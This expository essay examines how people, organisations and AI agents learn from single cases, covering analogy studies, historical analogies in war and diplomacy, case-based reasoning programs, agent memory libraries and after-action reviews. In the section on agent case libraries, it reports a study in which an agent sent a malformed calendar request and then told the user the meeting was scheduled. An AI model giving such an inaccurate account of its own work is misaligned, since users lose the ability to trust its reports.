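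In a more practical test, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught novices negotiation strategies through written cases. Novices who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately, and more help with the comparison led more people to use the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found that teams that analysed two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) later called such comparison the best-established way to help people apply an underlying principle to new cases.

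Comparing cases helps people find a general rule, which is a problem for anyone with only one case, and for those who have several but review them one at a time, as most organisations do. A story about a fortress and a story about a fire share little except that forces converge on a target from several directions, so that convergence is a good candidate for the rule. Two convoys that both travelled on a snowy Tuesday with the same drivers have much more in common, so comparing them would rule out far fewer explanations.

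### The one new thing

People sometimes learn a cause from a single exposure. Weaver (2015), in *How One-Shot Learning Unfolds in the Brain*, describes a diner who eats oysters for the first time, then their usual chicken, and breaks out in hives. The diner blames the oysters because the chicken has never caused a reaction before.

Lee, O'Doherty and Shimojo (2015), in *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain*, studied when people learn a causal lesson from a single event. In each of 40 rounds, participants watched short sequences of pictures, each followed by a gain or loss of money. One picture was rarer than the rest, and one sum of money appeared only once. Participants rated how likely each picture was to have caused that sum. When the rare picture had come before the sum, most of the 47 participants attributed the sum to it.

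Lee and colleagues tested a model in which people learn fastest about the candidate cause they are most uncertain about, and learn slowly about every candidate when they are about equally unsure of them all. It predicted participants' ratings better than the simpler explanation that people pair a new outcome with whatever else is new. About 40% of the moments at which the model predicted rapid learning involved familiar pictures. Brain scans of 20 participants also fitted the model. The hippocampus, a region important for memories of single events, became more active when the model predicted rapid learning.

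This is a sensible way to direct attention, since there is most to learn about the least known candidate, but it can lead people to the wrong cause. The chicken may have been off that evening, even if the diner had eaten chicken many times without getting sick. When an agency tries a new type of truck on the day that snow closes the pass, staff are likely to blame the truck rather than the snow. The experiment shows how fast people learn from one exposure but not how well, because it measured how strongly they linked a picture to a sum of money and did not test whether the link would hold up in later rounds.

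### Leaders and the last war

Governments face the same problem with fewer cases and higher stakes. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that statesmen learn most from events they lived through, especially those that came early in their careers and had large consequences for them or their country. He thought they focus more on what happened than on why, and so apply the lesson to situations that differ in ways that affect the outcome.

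Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938, in a dispute over negotiating with Mussolini. In 1956, as prime minister, he compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, with Mussolini, and sent troops after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. American pressure forced them out by the end of the year. The lesson "do not appease dictators" applies only to dictators who will keep taking more, and it is hard to tell which ones will. Nasser's taking control of a canal in his own country was weak evidence that he would.

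Yuen Foong Khong (1992) examined how such comparisons shaped the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Officials often compared South Vietnam with South Korea, which the United States had saved from a northern invasion in 1950. China had entered that war when American troops approached its border. Khong argues that the comparison helps explain both why Washington intervened in Vietnam and why it did so gradually, to avoid provoking China again. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, objected that the cases differed because in Korea a regular army had crossed a border, the United Nations had endorsed the response, and the South had a stable government. He thought a better comparison was France, which had lost its war in Vietnam in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, answered that France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home.

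So each side could list the flaws in the other's comparison, but deciding which differences mattered required a theory of why outside armies succeed or fail in such wars, and the officials disagreed about that too. One objection to Khong is that leaders may pick analogies to justify what they have already decided. Khong replies that the same analogies appear in private documents, where officials had less need to persuade the public. This weakens the objection, although officials also have to persuade one another.

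In the 1990s, Dan Reiter tested how far such lessons govern policy by studying how small states chose between alliances and neutrality after the two world wars. A state's own experience in the last war predicted its choice much better than the threat it faced. States generally stayed with a policy that had kept them safe and left one that had not. Germany invaded neutral Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands in 1940, and all three joined NATO in 1949. Sweden, which was also neutral, was not invaded and stayed out of NATO until 2024.

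Norway and Sweden began the war with much the same policy of neutrality. Germany wanted Norway's coast for naval bases and to protect shipments of iron ore from Sweden, which kept selling it the ore. The different fortunes of Norway and Sweden were weak evidence about whether neutrality works in general, but better evidence that it protects a country only while no stronger power needs its territory. The Swedish government could have reached that conclusion in 1945 by studying Norway's experience as closely as its own, though it might still have chosen to stay neutral.

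### Armies that watch other people's wars

Armies fight few wars, but they can also study those of other armies. Dozens of foreign officers observed the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the first between major powers in which both sides made heavy use of machine guns, barbed wire and trenches. Japanese infantry repeatedly attacked these defences. Japan lost nearly 60,000 men taking the fortress of Port Arthur, and it won the war.

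Many European officers concluded that determined infantry could still take a defended position if their commanders accepted the losses. Others, looking at the same battles, concluded that modern firepower required troops to spread out, dig in and rely on artillery. The British observer Ian Hamilton thought that cavalry with swords and lances had little future. Cavalry officers replied that both armies in Manchuria had used their cavalry badly, so the war proved nothing about good cavalry.

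The cavalry officers' reply had the right form, since nobody can observe the effect of a cause that was absent. But it was also convenient, and the same reply could be used to dismiss any foreign war. The conclusion about infantry needed a similar check. The Japanese often won by going round an open flank, and the Russians depended on a single railway thousands of miles long. On the Western Front after 1914 there was soon no open flank, and defenders could bring up reserves by rail faster than attackers could advance on foot. The lesson that attacks succeed, though with heavy losses, had been roughly true in Manchuria, but it depended on conditions that few of its supporters wrote down.

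A similar dispute over the war in Ukraine has sharpened since 2025. One side thinks that cheap drones have changed war everywhere, and that an army that waits for more evidence will suffer casualties before it adapts. In a July 2025 order, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attributed most of that year's casualties in Ukraine to drones. He called for the army to give every squad small, expendable drones, with priority for units in the Indo-Pacific. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated early that year that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

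The other side accepts most of these facts but attributes them to Ukraine's circumstances. Justin Bronk, at the same institute, argued in 2025 that NATO should not replace its traditional firepower with drones. Ukraine relies on drones partly because it has been short of shells, missiles and soldiers, and Russia has become very good at stopping drones. NATO has strong air forces, which could break through Russian air defences and use heavier weapons. Watling and Reynolds also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's explosive first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best in combination with artillery. The small drones that dominate the front line in Ukraine also cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, though defenders could use them against troops landing on a beach.

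Supporters of the drone lesson can reply that air superiority over Russia or China is itself a forecast, and that any army might face a shell shortage like Ukraine's after a few months of heavy fighting. That is a fair point, and the war in Ukraine cannot settle it because neither side has controlled the air. But the lesson contains two claims that depend on different conditions. The claim that troops must be able to survive under constant watch from cheap drones applies against any opponent that has them, which is now common. For drones to replace artillery, an army would need to face something like Ukraine's shortages, contested air and slow-moving front. The evidence is therefore much stronger for copying Ukraine's defences against drones than for copying its mix of weapons.

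### What a scope condition should contain

A useful scope condition starts with the reason the lesson works, because that reason determines which differences between cases matter. A dispatcher whose trucks have chained tyres can't tell whether "After snow, use the valley" applies, but could tell if the lesson explained that trucks lose their grip on the steep part of the pass, since chains restore grip. If chains raise the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3, the steepest slope the loaded truck can climb rises from 11% to 18%, so the 12% slope no longer stops it.

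The condition also has to be something the next person can check before deciding. Mitchell and colleagues built this into their method, which didn't count a correct rule as learned until it was stated in usable terms. A dispatcher can't measure grip from an office, but can read a snow report, look up a gradient and ask whether the trucks have chains. A foreign minister can't use "when the enemy will be hard to deter" as a condition, because that is what the minister is trying to find out.

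A lesson should separate what happened from what the writer inferred. The agency has seen loaded trucks without chains fail on a 12% slope. It has only calculated that empty trucks would fail on a 10% slope, so the next dispatcher should trust that claim less. Most lessons mix observation with inference, and AI agents often write theirs without stating any conditions for when they apply.

| Part of the lesson | For the pass |
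|---|---|
| What to do, and instead of what | Take the valley road instead of the pass |
| When, in terms someone can check | Packed snow on the pass and no chains on the trucks |
| Why | Tyres lose their grip on the 12% slope |
| What the agency has seen | One loaded convoy stuck for hours |
| What it has inferred | Empty trucks would do worse; chained trucks would get through |
| What would cancel it | A flood warning in the valley, or a new road that avoids the slope |

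The last row matters because the alternative also works only under certain conditions. A lesson that sends convoys away from snow can send them into a flood, a danger that was absent from the single episode the lesson came from.

Each needless condition the writer adds, such as the day being Tuesday, makes the lesson apply less often, but leaving out a needed one makes it apply where it shouldn't. With one case and a weak theory, the writer often can't tell which error is more likely. It may then be better to keep a record of the whole episode and let the next dispatcher judge how closely the new trip resembles it.

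## Reusing past cases instead of rules

A dispatcher who reads the full record of the late convoy can decide, for each new trip, which parts of that episode matter. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have built programs that work this way. The approach, called *case-based reasoning*, solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution. Nobody has to work out the lesson of an episode in advance, but judging which past case is similar takes much the same knowledge as writing a rule.

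### From reminding to a cycle

In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), the AI researcher Roger Schank described a man who complained that his wife never cooked his steak as rare as he liked. The complaint reminded a friend of a barber in England who, decades earlier, would not cut his hair as short as he asked. In both episodes, the person doing the work thought the request too extreme and ignored it. Schank inferred that people file episodes partly by their goals and by what went wrong. People may not often be reminded of past cases in this way, since most of Gick and Holyoak's students did not think of the fortress story when they needed it.

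Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group at Yale, turned the theory into a program called CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes how CYRUS grouped similar episodes, recorded once what they had in common, and filed each episode under the features that set it apart. A convoy library built this way would store the ordinary facts about winter trips once and file the late convoy under "no chains".

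Aamodt and Plaza also gave the field its standard description, a cycle of four steps. The program *retrieves* the most similar case, *reuses* its solution, *revises* the solution if it fails, and *retains* the new episode for later. The program can reuse either the old solution or the method that produced it. Suppose an earlier dispatcher rang the road office and then chose the quarry road. A program that copies the solution sends today's convoy by the quarry road, whatever the road's condition, while one that copies the method rings the road office again.

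### How the weights carry a theory

Many programs retrieve cases with a formula like this one:

similarity = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here sᵢ measures how alike two cases are on feature i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature.

Suppose the agency's library holds two trips, both on packed snow. In January, a convoy without chains got stuck on the pass, which has a 12% slope. In February, a convoy with chains climbed the quarry road, which has a 10% slope, and arrived on time. Today the pass has packed snow, the trucks have chains, and the dispatcher wants to know whether to send them over it. The formula subtracts 0.1 for each percentage point of difference in slope.

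| Feature | Likeness to the January trip | Likeness to the February trip | Equal weights | Weights based on grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Packed snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same use of chains | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Similar slope | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| *Similarity, equal weights* | *0.75* | *0.70* | | |
| *Similarity, weights based on grip* | *0.60* | *0.84* | | |

With equal weights, the program retrieves the January trip and the dispatcher avoids the pass, but with the other weights it retrieves the February trip and the dispatcher uses the pass. Neither record can show which weights are right. The second set comes from a causal theory that trucks stop when their tyres lose grip on a slope and that the road's name makes little difference, although the program contains this theory only as four numbers.

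Giving every feature equal weight is also an assumption about how much each one matters. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that identifies attacks on computer networks by comparing new traffic with stored records on 46 equally weighted features. Ten of those features describe packet lengths, so length counted ten times as much as the duration of the traffic.

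A program with many cases can learn its weights from them. PATDEX, a German system for diagnosing technical faults, adjusted its weights after each success or failure. An agency with only two snowy trips has too few cases to do this, so it has to base the weights on what people already believe about trucks and snow.

### A cook that remembers why a dish failed

In the 1980s, Kristian Hammond built CHEF, a program that planned Sichuan recipes, at Yale. When asked for stir-fried beef with broccoli, CHEF had two recipes in memory that each matched half of the request, beef with green beans and broccoli with tofu. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of research notes, CHEF ranked goals by how hard they would be to add to an existing plan. Swapping one vegetable for another is easy, so CHEF started from the beef recipe and replaced the beans with broccoli.

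CHEF then ran the recipe in a simulated kitchen, and the broccoli came out soggy. It used its rules about cooking to trace the cause. Beef gives off liquid when fried, and vegetables that cook in too much liquid lose their crispness. Based on this explanation, CHEF chose a general repair, splitting the step that cooked everything together. The new recipe was to fry the broccoli first, take it out, fry the beef, and put the broccoli back at the end.

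CHEF stored the repaired recipe with a warning linked to the features that had caused the problem. When a later request called for chicken with snow peas, the combination of meat and a crisp vegetable in a stir-fry triggered the warning before any cooking. CHEF could then start from the repaired beef recipe, although a plain chicken dish would have shared more ingredients with the request.

Hammond's CHEF could learn this from a single failure because it already had the rules about liquid and crispness. It used explanation-based learning to work out which situations would cause the failure again. The simulated kitchen ran on the same kind of rules, so CHEF could never discover a failure that those rules did not cover. As Aamodt and Plaza put it, the designers assumed that the model was strong enough to give the necessary feedback. A relief agency can learn from what happens on real roads,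 but it has no complete set of rules to explain those events.

### Arguing both sides from precedent

Courts also reason from single past cases, and lawyers on opposite sides cite different ones. Kevin Ashley, working with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, built a program called HYPO to imitate this kind of argument in American trade-secret law. To win a trade-secret case, a company must usually show that its information was valuable, that it made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the other side obtained or used it improperly.

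HYPO described each case along *dimensions*, which are factors that help one side more as they increase. For example, the more outsiders a company has told about a trade secret, the weaker its claim. The program treated one precedent as closer than another only if it shared with the new dispute every dimension that the other did, plus at least one more. It did not add up weights. If one precedent matched only on security measures and another only on disclosure to outsiders, neither was closer, and each side could use the one that suited it.

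Suppose a bakery makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements but reveals its recipe to a supermarket during negotiations, and the supermarket then sells a copy. HYPO would build an argument in three moves:

1. For the bakery, it cites a case in which a company with similar agreements won.
2. For the supermarket, it points out that the company in that case had told no outsiders, and cites another in which a company that revealed its secret in negotiations lost.
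3. For the bakery again, it replies that the losing company had taken no precautions at all.

It could then start from the supermarket's side and suggest changes to the facts that would strengthen or weaken either position. American officials argued over Vietnam in almost the same way in 1965, using Korea and France as precedents.

HYPO left the decision to the user, so it would not suit a dispatcher who needs an answer by seven o'clock, but it is useful for finding which differences between cases affect the answer. It needed less theory than CHEF because its designers had to state only which facts matter and which side each one favours, not how much each one counts.

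### Case libraries for AI agents

Language models have revived the method, because a model can adapt an old solution without hand-written rules. Typically, a program stores the text of each past task with what the agent did. A second model converts each task into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program finds the stored tasks whose lists are closest to the new task's list and adds those records to what the agent reads before it starts. This retrieval has weights too, but they are hard to interpret, and they reflect similarity in meaning rather than which features make a task succeed.

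In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that researches questions on the web and stores each task with its plan and whether it succeeded. On seven sets of questions, its score rose from 72.2% with no past cases to 77.9% with one and 78.5% with four. It fell to 78.1% with 32, perhaps because the extra cases were less relevant. In another test, cases collected on four of the sets raised the agent's score on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

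Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to select stored cases by predicting which would lead to success, instead of by similarity. The agent then worked through the questions in five rounds.

| Version of the agent | Score in round 1 | Score in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No stored cases | 78.65% | 84.47% |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84% | 84.85% |
| Cases chosen by predicted success | 80.46% | 85.44% |

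The version without cases improved by 5.8 points and the other two by about 5, so stored cases cannot explain the rise. By the last round, the cases added a point or less, so their value is uncertain even within this study, which used models from early 2025.

### Whether agents copy too closely

Xiong and colleagues studied one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. The more a new task resembled the past task an agent retrieved, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this *experience following*. On its own, it is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers. But when they replaced the driving agent's stored paths with the correct ones, it performed better from the start. So mistakes in the stored cases had been harming later work, and the agent's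 new mistakes could also enter the library.

They also compared several rules for deciding which finished tasks to store.

| What the agent added to its library | Hospital questions answered correctly | Car paths close to the correct one | Attacks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
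| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new case gave worse results than storing none, and clearly worse results for two of the agents. The best rule for choosing what to store relied on the correct answers, which an agent in real use does not have. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task.

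In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of copying with six newer models. Each agent completed a task with a calendar, mail or to-do service, then got a similar one. Between the two tasks, the researchers sometimes changed one detail of the service without announcing it. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the earlier experience being out of date.

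In one run, the calendar had renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the current tool description, which listed "guests", but it wrote "attendees" again. The service ignored the unknown field, so the meeting had no participants, but the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting. When the reference documentation left out what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with current experience, and 23% with outdated experience. Every agent with outdated experience began by using the old meaning.

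### When similar cases mislead

An up-to-date case can also be a poor guide. After the late convoy, a dispatcher might avoid the pass in July because the library's only case about it ended badly. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent assigned to check the statistics in a research paper. The agent retrieved a successful case about the same paper and code, but that case concerned how the paper's data were collected. The agent followed the shared context, skipped checking the arithmetic, and scored 0.333.

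Matching on the wrong features is more dangerous when the stored case is a procedure that the agent can run. In a simulated science laboratory, *STRATA* (2026) found that an agent retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar to its own but was the opposite, and followed it word for word. The agent scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory solved. *STRATA* then linked each such case to its opposite, so that retrieving one also brought up a warning about the other. This raised the average score from 78.7 to 96.7. PROTOS, a system from the 1980s, had similar links between neighbouring cases that differed in only a few features.

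Xiong and colleagues instead deleted a case after several uses if the tasks that had relied on it went badly. The hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%, and many of the deleted cases looked similar to new tasks but led to different outputs. With a less reliable judge of success, though, the same rule cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deletion also keeps a library from growing so large that searching it takes more time than it saves. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane argued in 1995 that a program should first delete cases whose problems other cases can solve, since a rarely used case may be the only one of its kind.

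### Keeping cases current

In tests by Xu and colleagues, giving agents a version number and an update notice raised their success with outdated experience from 46% to only 50%, even with complete documentation. Two other remedies worked better.

| Instruction added to the request | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
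| Read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result is safer because it does not depend on anyone having documented the change, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. When the researchers put the advice to read the documentation in the agent's general instructions instead of beside the request, success fell to 29%.

Agents also copied good habits. When the researchers wrote the earlier episode themselves and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents checked their own result in the new task, and 88% succeeded. A case library could therefore store the check along with the solution. For the convoy, it would record that the dispatcher rang the road office, so that the next dispatcher rings it too. However, these services were small and changed in only one detail, and real changes can be harder to spot.

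### Libraries that keep only successes

Suppose 50 convoys took the pass and 30 arrived on time, while 25 took the valley and 20 arrived on time. A case library that stores only the on-time trips would hold 30 cases for the pass and 20 for the valley. This makes the pass look better, although only 60% of its convoys arrived on time, compared with 80% for the valley.

Keeping the failures fixes this only if the reader can tell that they are failures. Xiong and colleagues' best library contained almost only successes, and their agents did badly with a mixture of successes and failures because they used the stored cases as examples to follow. Memento labels each case as a success or failure, and CHEF's cases carried an explanation. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, note that recent agent systems typically learn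 only from successes. Their own system also draws advice from failures, recoveries and clumsy successes. It raised the share of tasks completed by up to 14.3 points, but that figure is for all the kinds of advice combined.

A success can be misleading too if the method behind it was unsound. *Hippo* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, and the expected answer was that there were none. The program that wrote up the episode had seen that answer, and it advised reporting "not applicable" if no project qualified. Agents that retrieved this advice then answered "not applicable" in all eight attempts at each of three related tasks, although those tasks did have qualifying projects. After the developers hid the answer from the program and filtered out lucky successes, the stored advice described how to sort the projects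 and check their stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The developers made both changes at once, so either might explain the improvement.

### When to keep the case

Cases work better than rules where nobody has a good theory. From 1990, Lockheed used past cases to decide how to load an oven that hardened aircraft parts, because only a few experienced workers could do it well and they had no general method to write down. Engineers at the shipbuilder General Dynamics first wrote rules for choosing and fitting valves, but the rules proved brittle and hard to maintain, so the company replaced them with a case library. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the library handled 20,000 problems in under a year and cut costs by about 10% compared with the earlier manual procedure. This figure does not show how much better the cases were than the rules.

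A full record also preserves details whose importance nobody has noticed yet. The agency's first lesson, to send heavy convoys by the valley after snow, left out the chains. If the record of the trip mentions that the trucks had no chains, a later reader with a better theory can correct the lesson. That would be impossible if the agency had kept only the rule.

A written rule is better when people understand the mechanism and the next person can check whether the rule's conditions hold. A dispatcher who knows the slope and whether the trucks have chains doesn't need to search for a similar convoy. Rules are also safer when the reader is likely to copy a past case. Outdated experience lowered the performance of Xu and colleagues' agents by 53 percentage points when they had the whole earlier conversation, but by 20 to 30 points when they had notes or a saved script. The agents with notes looked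 things up more often. STRATA reports the same trade-off, in which concrete procedures help more when they fit and do more harm when they don't.

If a program has only one or two cases and always retrieves the nearest, it will offer the January convoy as advice for a trip in July. Requiring a minimum similarity helps, because the program can then report that it has no relevant case. The benefit of a retrieved case should be measured against having no case at all. In *After the Fix* (2026), agents failed 22 tasks after reading a flawed case and succeeded after reading a corrected one, but they also succeeded on all 22 without a case.

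## After-action reviews and what they achieve

Rules and case libraries both depend on someone having worked out what happened. Many organisations do this through an *after-action review*, a structured group discussion of what people intended, what happened, why, and what to change. The US Army developed it in the 1970s, and hospitals, fire services and companies have since adopted it. If the relief agency reviewed its late convoy this way, the dispatcher, drivers and loaders would go through the trip together on the evening the trucks arrived.

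Trials show fairly consistently that people do better after such reviews. But the people in these trials nearly always went on to do a similar task again, so the results are weak evidence that a review can find the cause of something that happened once.

### From umpires to lasers

Before the 1970s, umpires decided who won American training battles. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how they judged an assault based on factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire gave a lecture that focused on mistakes. Soldiers resented these lectures and often did not believe them.

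In 1973 the Army introduced a more objective way to establish who had shot whom. Soldiers wore numbers on their helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To hit an opponent, a soldier had to read the number, fire a blank and report the number to a controller, who passed it to a controller on the other side. The Army later used lasers and detectors for the same purpose. In the early trials, soldiers gathered on their own initiative to work out what had happened.

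The Army's researchers designed the after-action review to replace the lecture. A trainer who watched the exercise leads the discussion but does not belong to the unit, and asks open questions so that the soldiers reach their own conclusions. A platoon takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion about two hours. Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018), in *Debriefs*, describe five stages at the Army's combat training centres:

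1. The unit goes over what it meant to do.
2. It agrees on what actually happened.
3. It looks for the causes of the results, often concentrating on a few key issues.
4. It considers what to learn.
5. It looks ahead to the next day's mission.

In an invented example from Morrison and Meliza, the enemy destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground. The discussion reveals that a second platoon, which should have been covering the first, reached its position late. The company then looks for better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement. Recorded data can show when each platoon arrived and who hit whom, but not whether covering fire would have saved the first platoon, which is a counterfactual. The company will soon fight again, though, and can see whether better coordination helps.

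According to *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023), from the American wildfire-coordination group NWCG, line officers took about a decade to fully accept after-action reviews. The turning point was the 1991 Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers began reviewing their missions in foxholes and around vehicles.

The unit that plays the enemy at the National Training Center in California almost always beats the visiting brigades, although they have more troops, better equipment and advance knowledge of its methods. Enthusiasts often cite its record in support of after-action reviews, and its thorough reviews may be part of the reason it wins. But the unit also fights on the same ground many times a year, so its record is weak evidence that the reviews work.

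### What a group can remember

The Army's researchers took one of their models from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became an army historian in the Second World War. He could not reconstruct battles in the Pacific from official records, so he gathered the men who had fought and questioned them as a group. History News Network quotes his conclusion that "every fact of the fight was procurable". By the end of the war, he and his colleagues had held over 2,000 such interviews in Europe alone.

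In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) reports a conversation with Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall sat in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men, usually within a day of the fighting. He promised them anonymity, asked where they had been and what they had seen, and tried to fit their answers together. Brennan thought this worked very well. When he asked Marshall whether the men were telling a general what he wanted to hear, Marshall replied with something like "It's the best we can do."

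Marshall's most famous claim, made in *Men Against Fire* (1947) and reported by American Heritage, was that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat, and generally as few as 15%, ever fired their weapons. He also advised commanders to expect at most a quarter of their men to strike a real blow. These claims helped prompt the Army to change infantry training so that more soldiers would fire.

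To support such a figure, Marshall would have had to ask each man whether he had fired and record the answers. Brennan remembered that the subject came up only incidentally and that Marshall took a few cryptic notes. Marshall said he had filled about 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. In the interviews Brennan saw, Marshall spoke only to men still on the line, not to the wounded. Chambers concludes that the figure was probably a guess.

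A historian who worked with Marshall during the war defended him in a letter to American Heritage, insisting that the two had discussed how many men fired. He also believed that many American soldiers were not aggressive, but he said the statistics were Marshall's, so his letter supports the general impression more than the number. Marshall later reported that more than half of the infantry fired in Korea. If his first figure was a guess, there may have been no improvement for the new training to explain.

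Group interviews are better at establishing the order of events in one fight than at measuring how often something happens. The convoy's drivers could probably agree on when they reached the pass, but if one said that drivers never carry chains, the agency would have to count how many do. Allen and colleagues warn that poor reviews may reinforce a group's inaccurate account and spread responsibility so thinly that nobody fixes the problem.

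### How much performance improves

In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, totaling 2,136 people or teams. Performance after a review was better by an average of about two thirds of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.67), which they describe as an improvement of about 25%.

The percentage describes a change in rank, not in score. With a *d* of 0.67, the average reviewed team does better than about 75% of unreviewed teams, which puts it 25 percentage points above the middle. If convoys took ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, a *d* of 0.67 would save 40 minutes, or about 7% of the journey.

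Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur combined 61 studies in 2021, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average *d* of 0.79. This average and the one from the 2013 analysis are both large by the standards of psychology, but the 2013 average was raised by three samples with *d* between 2.83 and 4.71.

| Samples in the 2013 analysis | Number | Average *d* | Average *d* without the three extreme samples |
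|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team reviews aimed at the team, scored on team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team reviews aimed at the team, scored on individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Led by a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| No facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In simulations | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| In real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Compared with the same people's earlier performance | 29 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
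| Compared with people who had no review | 17 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli concluded that reviews work best when the participants, the aim and the measurement all concern the same thing, such as the team, but most of that advantage comes from the extreme samples. Facilitators seem to help, but only two samples lacked one. The effect was larger when people rated performance (1.07) than when it was measured objectively (0.58), perhaps because raters are more generous when they know someone has had a review.

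Two summaries of Keiser and Arthur's larger analysis differ on who should lead a review. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, written for American child-welfare agencies, reports that teams do better when they lead their own reviews, while individuals do better with an expert. *Debriefing*, a guide for teachers from the Australian Catholic University, reports that it makes no difference whether learners or experts lead. Both could be right, since opposite effects for teams and individuals might cancel out in the overall average. *After-Action Reviews* also reports that reviews longer than 20 minutes help individuals more than teams, and that less structured reviews can work too.

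The quality of the underlying studies is a bigger worry. Many did not assign people to reviews at random, and most of those in the 2013 analysis compared a group only with its own earlier performance, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli point out that studies with a separate comparison group found similar effects, which is reassuring, though those studies involved different people and tasks.

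Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished, and only 2 of the 31 studies in the 2013 analysis were unpublished ones. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli calculated that it would take 108 missing samples with no effect to bring the average effect below 0.20, but only 16 to bring it below 0.50. ACU rates the 2021 analysis lower in quality than the 2013 one because the 2021 analysis had mixed results from its checks for publication bias and did not analyse how much the effects varied between studies. *The effectiveness of debriefing in simulation-based learning for health professionals* (Levett-Jones and Lapkin, 2012) found ten randomised trials but did not average their results because the outcomes, comparison groups and methods were too different.

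In training, a benefit of about half the typical spread therefore seems more plausible than either headline figure. One large experiment found a benefit. Jarrett (2012), in *The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews*, assigned 492 students to 123 four-person teams that fought missions in a tank simulator. Teams that held reviews scored higher than those that did not, and were more cohesive and more confident in their abilities as a team.

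In Jarrett's experiment, teams that reviewed recordings of the mission did no better than teams that relied on memory. This is surprising, because the Army invested heavily in recording its battles and QIC-WD reports that objective records help on average. Perhaps four students who have just finished a short mission remember enough to review it without a recording, whereas each soldier in a battalion spread over miles of desert saw only a small part of the battle.

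### Reviewing what went well

People usually hold reviews after something has gone wrong, so whose choices get examined depends on the result, much as in outcome bias. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, argued that this wastes information, because a successful attempt can include mistakes or depend on luck. They tested this with 98 soldiers in an elite Israeli unit learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorised a route, then tried to reach about five points along it as quickly as possible without looking at a map.

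After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with each soldier. Commanders in one company asked only about failures, as usual, while those in the other also asked about the decisions behind successes. The scores below come from the three exercises that Ellis and Davidi used to compare the companies.

| Exercise | Failures only | Failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
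| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that also reviewed its successes improved by 30 points, and the other by 17. But it started lower, so it may have had more room to improve. Ellis and Davidi report a p-value of 0.05 for the difference in improvement, though the test statistic they give corresponds to about 0.055. Their calculation also treats the soldiers as independent, but the army allowed the researchers to assign only whole companies. With one company in each group, any difference in weather, leadership or morale could have affected the result. The army also refused to let any soldiers go without reviews, so the experiment could not test whether reviews are better than none.

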